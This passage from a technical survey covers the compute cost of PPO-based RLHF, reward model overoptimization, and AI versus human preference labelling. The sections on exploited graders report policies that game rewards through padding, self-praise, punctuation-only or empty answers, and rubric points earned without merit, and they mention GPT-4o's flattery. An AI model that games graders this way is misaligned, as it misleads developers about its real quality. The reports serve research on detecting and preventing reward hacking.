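Five of the six timings are roughly proportional to the amount of arithmetic. Training takes a little over three times as long as scoring, as the formula predicts. The exception is generation, which takes six times as long as a scoring call that does the same amount of arithmetic. The whole PPO step took 122.6 seconds. SFT on the same batch would need only the 24.7 seconds of policy training, so PPO took five times as long.

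Much of the gap between a PPO step and a supervised step comes from reloading the policy's weights for every token it generates. A policy with 7 billion parameters has 14 GB of weights. An 80 GB A100 reads about 2 TB per second and can do 312 trillion operations per second, so reading the weights takes 7 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.045 milliseconds. Generating a 256-token answer therefore takes 1.8 seconds, but the reward model needs only about 12 milliseconds of arithmetic to process it.

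With larger batches, more answers share each read of the weights. The next table gives the best possible speeds on that A100, ignoring the key-value cache and all other delays.

| Answers written at once | Tokens per second | Arithmetic capacity in use | Time for 1,024 answers of 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 143 | 0.6% | 31 minutes |
| 16 | 2,290 | 10% | 1.9 minutes |
| 64 | 9,140 | 41% | 29 seconds |
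| 128 | 18,300 | 82% | 14 seconds |

Real systems gain less from larger batches. *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one copy of a model generated 103 tokens per second when writing one answer and 1,453 when writing 24, which is 14 times the speed for 24 times as many answers. One reason is that the answers share the model's weights but each needs its own cache. With 64 answers of 2,048 tokens, the Llama 3 caches take up 17 GB, and the GPU has to read all of them, plus the 14 GB of weights, to add one token to each answer.

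Software can slow generation as much as memory does. For every token, the CPU must start many small operations on the GPU, which may finish each one and wait for the next. Nvidia's CUDA Graphs feature reduces this delay by recording the sequence of operations once and replaying it. When Mei and colleagues turned it off, generation took 104.6 seconds instead of 44.2, and the PPO step took more than seven times as long as SFT would have.

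### Why profiles of generation differ

Published profiles of PPO differ on the share of time spent on generation. The best-known figure is 80 percent, which Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured in *OpenRLHF* with Llama 2 7B on A100s. They attributed this to the memory bottleneck, and added that systems which keep all four models on the same GPUs leave too little memory for large batches. Wang and colleagues found that generation took over 68.4 percent of the time with Llama 3.1 8B and answers of up to 2,048 tokens, on eight L40S GPUs, which have slower memory than A100s.

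*HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a lower figure, 58.9 percent, for the policy's training and generation combined, so the share for generation alone must be smaller. The main tests ran on A100s with prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each. All four models were the same size, so the critic's training and the three scoring calls took up a good part of each step.

They also made every answer the same length, which removes a common source of delay. Wang and colleagues found that the median answer in a million real chatbot conversations was 378 tokens long, but 5 percent were longer than 1,373 tokens. When lengths vary this much, most answers finish early and the GPUs spend the end of the generation stage on a few long ones, at low speed because the batch is small.

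Slow generation software also raises generation's share of the time. The version of Nvidia's NeMo-Aligner that Sheng and colleagues tested for comparison had no key-value cache, and generation took up to 81.2 percent of its time. With Microsoft's open system DeepSpeed-Chat, Xiao and colleagues measured over 85 percent for generation and only 10 percent for training. The policy and critic in their example shared one set of weights, so there was less to train. In timings by Mei and colleagues, generation took 36 percent of the time with CUDA Graphs and 57 percent without.

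Generation can also take a small share of a step's time because the rest of the step is slow. Hu and colleagues timed OpenRLHF and a tuned version of DeepSpeed-Chat on 1,024 prompts, using A800s, a variant of the A100 for the Chinese market. With a 7-billion-parameter model, generation took 56 percent of the time in OpenRLHF and 69 percent in DeepSpeed-Chat. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it took 50 percent in OpenRLHF and 33 percent in DeepSpeed-Chat. But the 70-billion run took 10,407 seconds in DeepSpeed-Chat and 4,489 in OpenRLHF, so generation was still slower in DeepSpeed-Chat.

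All these profiles describe RLHF with answers of at most a couple of thousand tokens. As models began to reason at length before answering, generation took up more of the running time. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), an updated paper on the same software, reports that generation often takes over 90 percent of the running time for both RLHF and RLVR.

### What the reward model costs

Training a reward model takes little compute. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's for one pass over the rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Even if every prompt had nine answers and every text filled the model's context, that would take 0.25 petaflop/s-days, a twentieth of the compute for the SFT run. Changing the learning rate by up to 50 percent made little difference, but the model quickly overfitted when OpenAI trained it for more passes.

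OpenAI used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of all three sizes. A 175-billion-parameter version could predict the labellers' choices somewhat better, but in early experiments the smaller one gave equally strong policies. The larger model would have taken up to 7 petaflop/s-days to train, about as much as the rest of PPO without the web text. Using it would have taken far more compute than training it, because developers usually start the critic as a copy of the reward model. A larger reward model therefore means a larger critic, which needs 16 bytes of memory per parameter and trains at every step.

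Mei and colleagues timed a PPO step with a policy of 70 billion parameters and a reward model and critic of 7 billion each. The step took 547 seconds. The reward model took 12.6 seconds of that and the critic took 48, most of it for training. The reference model, which has to be as large as the policy, took 63.5 seconds just to process the answers.

Some developers have used larger reward models in the hope of better results. Sheng and colleagues tested a 13-billion-parameter policy with a reward model and a critic of 70 billion parameters each. By the earlier rule, this setup needs about 1,490 GB of memory, seven times as much as SFT on the same policy.

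Frozen models can still slow a step down when GPU memory is short. To make room for larger batches, Hu and colleagues configured DeepSpeed-Chat to keep its reward and reference models in CPU memory and copy them to the GPUs when needed. At 70 billion parameters, the scoring stage took 2,013 seconds with this setup, compared with 323 seconds in OpenRLHF, which gave the models separate GPUs.

### DeepSpeed-Chat

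DeepSpeed (2023), a Microsoft project that makes software for training large models, released DeepSpeed-Chat in April 2023. It became the first widely used open system that could take a pretrained model through all three InstructGPT steps, and it did so with a single script. Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues (2023) wrote in *DeepSpeed-Chat* that earlier open systems often used less than 5 percent of a machine's capacity.

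Yao and colleagues estimated that generation made up only about 20 percent of the computation in a PPO step but could take much of the time. DeepSpeed-Chat therefore rearranged the policy's weights when switching between generation and training. On a machine with several GPUs, they reported that it ran 6 to 19 times as fast as Colossal-AI, a rival system.

| Policy | GPUs | SFT | Reward model | PPO |
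|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters | 8 A100s (40 GB) | 2.5 hours | 15 minutes | 10.8 hours |
| 66 billion parameters | 64 A100s (80 GB) | 82 minutes | 5 minutes | 7.5 hours |

PPO took about four times as long as SFT for the smaller model and five and a half times as long for the larger one, although the two stages used different amounts of data. The PPO stage covered about 132,000 prompts of 256 tokens, with answers of the same length. Yao and colleagues priced this stage at $290 for a model with 13 billion parameters and $5,120 for one with 175 billion. The 175-billion-parameter run took 20 hours on 64 GPUs, and its price was about a ninth of the minimum-wage budget for labelling 64,832 comparisons.

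The prices exclude the labels and the first two steps, and they depend on a very small reward model. The reward model and the critic each had 350 million parameters, so the runs avoided most of the cost of having four models. At about 10N operations per token, the largest run kept its GPUs at roughly 16 percent of peak speed. That was a clear improvement on 5 percent, but newer systems soon overtook it. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, 16 GPUs and 1,024 prompts, the tuned DeepSpeed-Chat took 855 seconds, while OpenRLHF took 471 seconds in 2024 and 237 in 2025.

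### PPO against offline training

Developers can avoid most of this computation by training on a fixed set of answers that a reward model has already scored. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, compared PPO with three such offline methods at Nvidia, using 8-billion-parameter models and 100,000 examples. PPO took 730 A100 GPU-hours, while the offline methods took between 27.5 and 65, including data preparation.

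The method that used the least compute trained only on high-scoring answers, and GPT-4 rated the result below plain SFT. The best method added each answer's score to its prompt during training, then asked for a high score when people used the model. It took 65 GPU-hours, and GPT-4 gave it an average of 7.06 out of 10 on 160 test prompts, compared with 7.02 for PPO and 6.45 for SFT. Human reviewers also found it about as helpful as PPO, but did not check whether the answers were true.

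PPO cost 11 times as much, though by arithmetic the ratio would be about three. Much of the difference came from the software. The researchers had optimised generation in only one way, and their GPUs often sat idle while one model waited for another. They also spread PPO over 96 GPUs, more than models of this size needed, to find problems that would appear with 70 billion parameters. DeepSpeed-Chat trained a larger policy on more prompts in a tenth of the GPU time (72 GPU-hours), partly because its critic was tiny and its answers were short.

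## Unstable runs and exploited reward models, 2022–2026

The GPU-hours and prices above come from runs that produced a usable model, but developers also pay for runs that fail. In some failed runs, the optimisation breaks down and training stops making progress because the policy moves abruptly away from the reference model, its answers become nearly identical, or the critic's value estimates are wrong. In others, the optimisation works but the reward is wrong. The policy learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates, so the score keeps rising while people like the answers less. For example, if the reward model slightly favours length, the policy may learn to explain why ice floats in four paragraphs when one sentence would be enough.

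Better settings can cure an unstable optimiser. They do much less about a faulty reward, because a stable optimiser exploits it too.

### Keeping PPO stable

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, studied how PPO goes wrong in a 7-billion-parameter chat model. In an ordinary run, the reward rose and the training loss settled, but neither people nor GPT-4 found the answers better, because the policy had converged on a few patterns that the reward model scored too highly. Zheng and colleagues call this pattern collapse. As it happened, the KL divergence from the reference model grew sharply, answers became longer, and perplexity fell, meaning that the policy gave higher probability to each token it produced. They recommend watching these figures rather than the reward.

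Pattern collapse involves both unstable training and reward model exploitation. The reward model scored certain patterns too highly, and loosely controlled updates let the policy shift towards them.

PPO's stability depends partly on its critic. For each token, PPO computes an advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. Suppose an untrained critic predicts a reward of 2.0 for every unfinished answer, while real answers earn about 0.8. Every token then looks worse than expected, and PPO makes even the good ones less likely. Normalising the advantages (subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation) removes an error shared by all tokens, but not errors that vary from token to token. Zheng and colleagues found that training the critic alone before the policy's first update made the run more stable. It mattered little whether the critic started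 as a copy of the reward model or of the SFT model. GRPO avoids the problem because it has no critic.

Extreme rewards can also destabilise a run. If recent rewards average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, normalising turns a reward of 1.1 into 0.2 and an outlier of 3.0 into 4.0, which is 20 times as large. Clipping normalised rewards at 0.3 reduces the outlier to 1.5 times the ordinary reward.

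Zheng and colleagues tested these and other changes separately.

| Change to PPO | Result |
|---|---|
| Dividing rewards by their running standard deviation | No clear benefit |
| Normalising and clipping rewards | Stable for a time, but warning signs kept growing |
| Normalising and clipping advantages | Similar to clipping rewards, but harder to tune |
| KL penalty with a weight of 0.05 | Stable for much longer |
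| Bonus for varied output | Could work, but training collapsed when one setting changed by 10 percent |
| Different margins for clipping the probability ratio | Little difference, and less stable than a KL penalty |
| Clipping large gradients | No clear difference |
| Skipping SFT | Failed, with a severe loss of language ability |

The team ran most of these tests on a subset of its Chinese data, judged them by their training curves, and stopped them once the pattern was clear. The tests are therefore better evidence about stability than about the quality of the final answers. The result for the KL penalty differs from that of Anthropic's team, which saw little effect in 2022 but used a weight of 0.001, one-fiftieth of the weight in these tests.

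PPO-max, a recipe that combined the most useful changes, stayed stable for 10,000 steps. Human reviewers preferred the resulting English model on 62 percent of harmful prompts and its SFT version on 5 percent. On ordinary requests, they preferred the PPO-max model 44 percent of the time and the SFT version 30 percent.

Some failures come from details that papers rarely mention. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project with open models and listed more than 20 such details. Several concern the special token that ends an answer. The reward model learns to give a meaningful score only at that token, so an answer that gets cut off has no valid score. Huang and colleagues shifted the scale so that human-written summaries averaged 0, then gave cut-off answers a fixed reward of −1. They also warn against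 the common shortcut of using the end token as padding, the filler that makes all texts in a batch the same length. Training software ignores padding, so a model trained this way never learns to end its answers.

Dropout also interferes with PPO because it randomly switches off parts of the network during training. PPO tracks the ratio between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability when it was generated. This ratio should be exactly 1 before the first update, but with dropout on, the same weights give the token two different probabilities, which adds noise to both the ratio and the KL penalty. Since 2025, developers have traced other breakdowns to numerical differences between generation and training software.

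Huang and colleagues explain the reasons for most of these details, but they tested the effect of removing only one, the scaling of rewards within each batch. The model trained with scaling wrote shorter summaries, which won less often against human ones. At equal lengths, summaries from the two versions did about equally well, so scaling had mainly changed how much the model wrote.

### How far a policy can follow its reward model

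Overoptimization is hard to measure with people, because tracking true quality throughout many runs takes a huge number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs, then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each reward model. The gold model scored the policy's answers during training, but those scores were not used to train the policy.

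The small model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α sets how quickly true quality improves and β how strongly the curve bends down. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β × d.

For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.5, the score peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence reaches 7.4. If training continues to a KL divergence of 55, all the improvement is gone. Lowering β to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to a KL divergence of 20.

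Larger reward models had lower values of β, while α stayed about the same, so the policy could train longer and end up better. More data helped too, but less predictably. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

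The KL penalty did not raise the peak gold score. In these experiments the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. This is compatible with the stability Zheng and colleagues got from the penalty, since a policy that stays close to its starting point also stays short of the collapse. But Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend on their settings. By their formula, dividing the same distance d into k rounds, with a reward model trained on fresh labels for each, would add β × d × log k to the final score, but they did not test this.

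Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out what the number of comparisons contributes. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the attainable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the two sets the limit, so a developer with few comparisons gains nothing from letting the policy move further, and buying more labels doesn't help if the policy is kept close to its starting point. Because of the logarithm, extra labels raise the limit slowly. Doubling a set of 60,000 raises it by only about 3 percent.

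Experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons fitted this pattern well, even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, though, log M without the square root fitted almost equally well. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy. Neither study included human error. If labellers reward a confident falsehood, a gold model trained on their choices also gives it a high score, so the measured overoptimization does not include that mistake.

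### Exploited graders, 2025–2026

OpenAI had a problem with faulty human feedback in GPT-4o, which became excessively flattering. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) attributes this partly to reinforcement learning on users' preferences. Most of the recent experiments, however, concern language models that grade answers against a rubric or a reference answer. These graders often replace a reward model, and policies exploit them in much the same way.

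In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. They graded some runs with GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap, and others with GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate and costs much more to run. Every 25 steps, they used three leading models to check whether the policy deserved the rubric points it had just begun to earn. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, all three rejected 39 percent of the new medical points early in training and 65 percent by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

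The cheap grader often gave full credit to answers that met only half of a requirement or mentioned the right topic without making the required claim. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the cheap grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the end.

A stronger grader could not make up for gaps in the rubric. When strong models judged the answers without a rubric, they preferred the original model's answers to those of the model trained with the stronger grader. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the rubric's points rewarded the model for including something, and few covered mistakes or padding.

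The timing of exploitation is hard to predict. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a small bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or the model's praise for its own answer. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It did so sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. A model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

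Graders can fail on much simpler input. According to *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4o marked some punctuation-only answers correct up to 35 percent of the time, while reward models trained to resist such answers almost never did. A grader with a high accuracy score can still be exploited. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) compared two graders that scored 98 and 93 percent on ordinary answers. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate grader in all three runs and the other in one of three.

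Lyu and colleagues could predict which flaw in the grader a policy would exploit first. For each kind of empty answer, they multiplied how often the starting policy wrote it by how often the grader accepted it. In all 12 main runs that showed exploitation, the policy first exploited the kind with the highest product. All 12 used hard problems, on which an empty answer may be the only one in its group to earn a reward. Before these runs, the researchers had trained the policy to produce empty answers occasionally. Three runs without that training showed no exploitation in 300 steps, so the experiments do not show how common the problem is in practice.

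Some remedies add little computing to a run. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that ignoring a random 30 to 50 percent of the rubric's points at each step makes the reward harder to exploit. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a penalty on large gradients that let a weaker grader match a stronger one on school mathematics. Ensembles, which Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) list among the remedies in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, add more, because scoring every answer with four reward models takes about four times the computing of scoring it with one.

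### What failed runs cost

Suppose a developer stops three runs a third of the way through before a fourth one succeeds. The failed runs together use as much compute as one full run, so the total is twice that of the successful run. For OpenAI's summarisation policy, the total would be 15,360 GPU-hours instead of 7,680. It would be about 10,000 GPU-hours if the developer noticed each failure a tenth of the way through, and about 30,700 if the developer noticed each one only at the end.

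Testing six settings before the main run, for a tenth of a run each, adds 60 percent to the cost. These short trials may also miss problems that appear late, such as the exploitation that began at step 478.

Saving the policy regularly limits the damage. The run that peaked at step 200 and continued to step 450 spent more than half its steps making the model worse on HealthBench, but a developer who had saved a copy at step 200 could still use it. Over 450 steps, saving the weights of a 7-billion-parameter policy every 25 steps would produce 18 copies of 14 GB each, or 252 GB. Resuming training from any copy also requires the optimiser's data, which brings the total to about 2 TB for the policy alone.

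Finding the best copy costs more than storing it. Measuring one copy's win rate to within five percentage points takes about (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.05)² = 384 human comparisons. Testing 18 copies takes roughly 6,900 comparisons, which would cost $4,800 at the 69 cents per pair in the minimum-wage budget, or $66,000 at the specialist's $9.50. Language models can judge the copies instead, but with three judges, 300 prompts and ten rubric points per prompt, 18 copies need 162,000 separate judgements.

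Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal in the policy's own probabilities. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four runs, this figure peaked within 100 steps of the three judges' best score. The grader's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it didn't show when to stop training.

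If the reward model is flawed, restarting from an earlier copy leads to the same problem. The developer has to buy new comparisons, retrain the reward model and run the policy training again. Staff time adds to the cost, and Patel and AJ write that reinforcement learning needs much larger engineering teams than pretraining. There is little public data on how often runs fail. Zheng and colleagues call the cost of trial and error "huge" and say it discourages researchers from attempting RLHF, but they give no figures.

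### Whether good defaults make PPO routine

Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence that PPO can be routine. They used one learning rate for SFT, reward modelling and PPO, without searching for the best value, and trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from four random starting points each. Quality improved with size, and GPT-3.5 preferred the best large model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80 percent of the time. PPO-max also ran for a long time without trouble. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes PPO's place as the standard RLHF algorithm to its limits on each update. Patel and AJ expected the large laboratories to keep using their own versions of PPO.

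Two of the twelve runs still failed, both with the smallest model. They reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to human ones less than 20 percent of the time. One of the policies had started omitting the spaces between words. PPO had still optimized the reward successfully, since both runs earned a higher total reward than the others even after KL penalties of about 2.5 and 4.3 points. The reward model is the more likely cause. At that size it agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40 percent of pairs, compared with 73 and 77 percent for the larger reward models.

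Huang and colleagues took most of their default settings from OpenAI's project, which had already used compute to search for learning rates separately at each stage. The task was familiar and the summaries were at most 53 tokens long, so the same settings may not suit long conversations. For a known task with short answers, a developer can reasonably expect PPO to run without a large search for settings.

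That expectation does not hold for the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues used the same training settings in their four main runs and changed only the subject and the grader. All four runs finished training, but in both runs with the cheap grader, the judges' scores stopped improving partway through while the grader's score kept rising.

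## Replacing human labels with AI labels, 2022–2026

A human comparison costs between 69 cents and $9.50 in the budgets above, and it loses value as the policy improves. Since 2022, developers have increasingly used a language model to make the comparisons instead, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The rest of the pipeline can stay the same.

AI labels cost far less than human ones and have produced equally good policies on some tasks. Many developers now also have a language model grade every rollout, so they pay for grading throughout training as well as paying once for preference labels.

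### How a language model compares two answers

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used AI labels to make an Anthropic assistant less harmful. They gave a language model a conversation, two possible replies and a principle for choosing between them, such as preferring the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". They wrote 16 principles and picked one at random for each comparison, which made the reward model more robust than using the same principle every time.

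The label was the judge's probability for the answer "A" divided by its total probability for "A" and "B", so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 gave a label of 0.67 for A. These soft labels worked much better than labels rounded to 0 or 1. When the judge reasoned in writing first, however, it usually settled on one reply, and the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme replies. A reward model that fits a label t exactly gives the two replies scores that differ by log(t/(1 − t)), which is 4.6 for a label of 0.99 but only 0.4 for a label of 0.6.

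The reward model learned harmlessness from 182,831 AI comparisons and helpfulness from 135,296 human ones. Crowdworkers rated the resulting policy more harmless than one trained entirely on human labels. The test somewhat favoured the AI labels, though. The older human labels came from workers who had simply chosen the more harmless reply, which was probably often a refusal to discuss the subject. In the final test, Anthropic told workers to prefer replies that explained the objection.

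Developers who rely on human labels have to collect them again when they change their definition of a good answer, while those who use an AI judge can rerun it with a new principle. When the model Anthropic was training became too harsh with users, the team rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory replies, which seemed to help.

### Quality and price against human labels

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared human and AI labels directly. The Google team trained pairs of policies, one on human labels and the other on AI labels, using Reddit summaries from OpenAI's project and conversations from Anthropic's. To label the summaries, PaLM 2 Large was given a post and two summaries, generated an explanation of which was better, and then gave probabilities for the answers "1" and "2".

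The order of the summaries affected the judge's choice. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two summaries, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times in 18 percent of cases, nearly always the first. The smallest version of PaLM 2 did so in 56 percent of cases, nearly always choosing the second. They therefore ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results, which doubles the number of calls. If a judge gives 0.7 to whichever summary comes first, each summary averages 0.5 and the label favors neither.

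People then evaluated the finished policies.

| Result, as judged by people | AI labels | Human labels | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the SFT model's | 71% | 73% | – |
| Helpful replies preferred to the SFT model's | 63% | 64% | – |
| Replies rated harmless | 88% | 76% | 64% |

In direct comparisons, people showed no significant preference between the policies trained on human and AI labels, on either summaries or helpfulness. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the SFT model. Correcting for length lowered their summary win rates against that model to 59 and 61 percent, so much of their gain came from length, but the two policies still performed about equally.

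The AI labels agreed with the human ones on 78 percent of summary pairs. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 73 to 77 percent agreement between people, because Lee and colleagues kept only pairs on which the human labeller was confident. The reward model trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately than the one trained on human labels (74 percent against 79), but it produced an equally good policy.

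Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost 6 cents and a human label 67 cents. The AI figure uses GPT-4's 2023 prices of $0.03 per thousand input tokens and $0.06 per thousand output tokens. Each label took two calls, each with 830 input tokens and 61 output tokens, for a total of $0.057. The human figure uses Google Cloud's list price of about 11 cents per 50 words, for a post and two summaries totalling 304 words. The human figure happens to be close to the 69 cents in the minimum-wage budget. Neither figure includes the cost of training the labellers or setting up the system.

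Prices have since fallen sharply. *RubricEM* (2026), a paper on training with rubrics, uses prices of $0.50 per million input tokens and $3.00 per million output tokens for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. At those prices, the same label costs 0.12 cents. Labelling all 64,832 pairs from OpenAI's summarisation project would cost $78, compared with $44,800 for people paid the minimum wage. If the judge wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning in each call, the total would be about $440.

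### UltraFeedback and open models

By 2023 the leading companies trained on preferences routinely, but few open models did, mainly because there was little public preference data. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to produce some. It took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and collected four answers to each from models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, giving its reasons. The scores yielded 340,025 preference pairs, about five times as many as OpenAI had collected from people for summaries.

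A reward model trained only on this data predicted human choices with 66.8 percent accuracy, averaged over four human-labelled datasets. Adding public human comparisons to the training data raised the average to 71.0 percent. Nearly all of the gain came on the three datasets that had contributed training examples; accuracy on the fourth rose only from 65.1 to 65.2 percent. The human data may therefore have helped mostly because it came from the same sources as the test questions.

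### Skywork-Reward-V2: a small human set and 40 million pairs

After UltraFeedback, AI-labelled datasets multiplied, but their quality varied. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million public preference pairs from more than 40 sources. At 69 cents each, new human labels for all of them would have cost about $28 million. The team, at the Chinese company Skywork AI, had people check a small part and used their decisions to guide the rest. The work began with a loop:

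1. Language models write notes on each pair, covering the type of task, whether it has an objective answer, how controversial it is, and what a good answer should contain.
2. People check a small set of pairs with the help of the notes, search engines and AI assistants, but make the final decision themselves. These "gold" pairs serve as the test set.
3. A reward model trains on "silver" pairs, which language models have labelled.
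4. The team tests this reward model on the gold pairs and searches the unchecked pool for pairs similar to those it found difficult. Every gold pair it gets wrong brings in eight similar pairs. A correct prediction made with probability p brings in 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so a probability of 0.69 brings in three and 0.95 brings in one.
5. Several language models label the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. Their combined answers become silver labels, and the loop returns to the third step.

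The team repeated this loop eight times and collected about a million pairs. It then processed the remaining tens of millions without people. It checked the existing labels with the best reward model from the loop and a "gold" reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. If the best model agreed with a label, language models did not judge the pair again. A pair stayed in the dataset if its label agreed with the gold model and with either the best model or the language-model judges. This left about 26 million pairs.

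Liu and colleagues trained eight reward models on these pairs. The strongest, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 percent on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8, and GPT-4o, used as a judge, averaged 70.4. An experimental version that was also trained on rejected pairs with their labels reversed reached 88.6, which suggests that many of the rejected labels had been wrong. Reasoning models still did better on hard problems. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can choose the correct answer, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 86.2 at its highest effort setting and the 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 80.0.

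Filtering mattered more than the size of the dataset. In an earlier version of the dataset, a model trained with 12 million added unfiltered pairs did no better than one trained on the small starting set. A model trained on a filtered sample of about 290,000 pairs, 1.8 percent of that version, beat the previous best open model.

The team also tested the parts of the pipeline in a single round of the loop. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which may be noise. Giving those models similar gold pairs as examples added 0.9 points, and human filtering raised the score by 2.3 points over the starting model. The benefit of human work depended heavily on tools. In a separate test, people who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had the AI-written notes, and 3.2 points when they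 had search engines and AI assistants as well.

### Choosing which pairs people label

The simplest way to divide labeling between people and AI is by subject, as Anthropic did when it used people for helpfulness and a model for harmlessness. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes a later hybrid method that added human feedback to keep answers helpful, because AI feedback had made models more harmless but sometimes less correct.

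Combining human and AI labels may not improve on human labels alone. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on similar amounts of both, and the resulting policy beat the SFT model 71 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for human labels alone. The difference was not significant. They suggested trying far more AI labels than human ones, or training the policy with AI labels first and then refining it with human ones.

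Another option is to send people the pairs on which they would add the most. Liu and colleagues compared levels of human agreement for each method of labelling:

| Who labels | Objective tasks | Subjective tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People alone | 81% | 76% |
| Both, with retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

Using a person instead of a language model to label a pair raises agreement by 6 percentage points if the pair is objective and 13 if it is subjective. About a quarter of Skywork's pairs were subjective. If people labelled only those, average agreement would rise from 72 to 75 percent, compared with 80 percent if people labelled everything. So a quarter of the human labels would provide about two-fifths of the improvement. Labelling only the subjective pairs by hand does worse than having people and models work together, but it needs no new tools.

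To find a better rule, researchers need pairs that several kinds of labeller have judged. MultiPref, a public dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) describes, has 10,461 pairs with four human labels each. Two of the labels come from people with a graduate degree in the subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers. The dataset also records how long each label took and whether the preference was clear or slight. A developer can use this information to see where a crowdworker's label is as good as an expert's and where an expert is worth paying for.

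### HelpSteer3 and the case for new human labels

Nvidia chose to pay for new human labels in 2025. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argued that a dataset labelled by GPT-4 can be no better than GPT-4's judgement, which was less accurate than that of the best reward models trained on human data. GPT-4 also tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it, and OpenAI's terms can restrict commercial use of such data.

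Nvidia's dataset has 40,476 samples labelled by more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Labellers needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience in software for code, and fluency for other languages. Three to five people judged each sample. Nvidia let them search the web but, unlike Skywork, banned language models. If each label took three minutes and labellers earned $30 an hour, three labels per sample would cost about $182,000 in wages.

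Wang and colleagues tested HelpSteer3 by training the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model on it and on other datasets. The best model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 82.4 percent on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model detects small errors despite differences in style. Models trained on two datasets that mixed human and AI labels scored 76.3 and 73.6 percent, and one trained on Nvidia's earlier human-labeled dataset scored 77.3 percent.

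Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model soon beat this result, scoring 92.8 percent on the same benchmark. This is good evidence for combining people and models but weaker evidence for doing without people, because Skywork's starting data included public datasets that other organisations had paid people to label, and Liu and colleagues could not get satisfactory results from fully automatic filtering. They note that they could not afford to run the newest reasoning models at that scale, so stronger judges might now do better.

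### Grading every rollout

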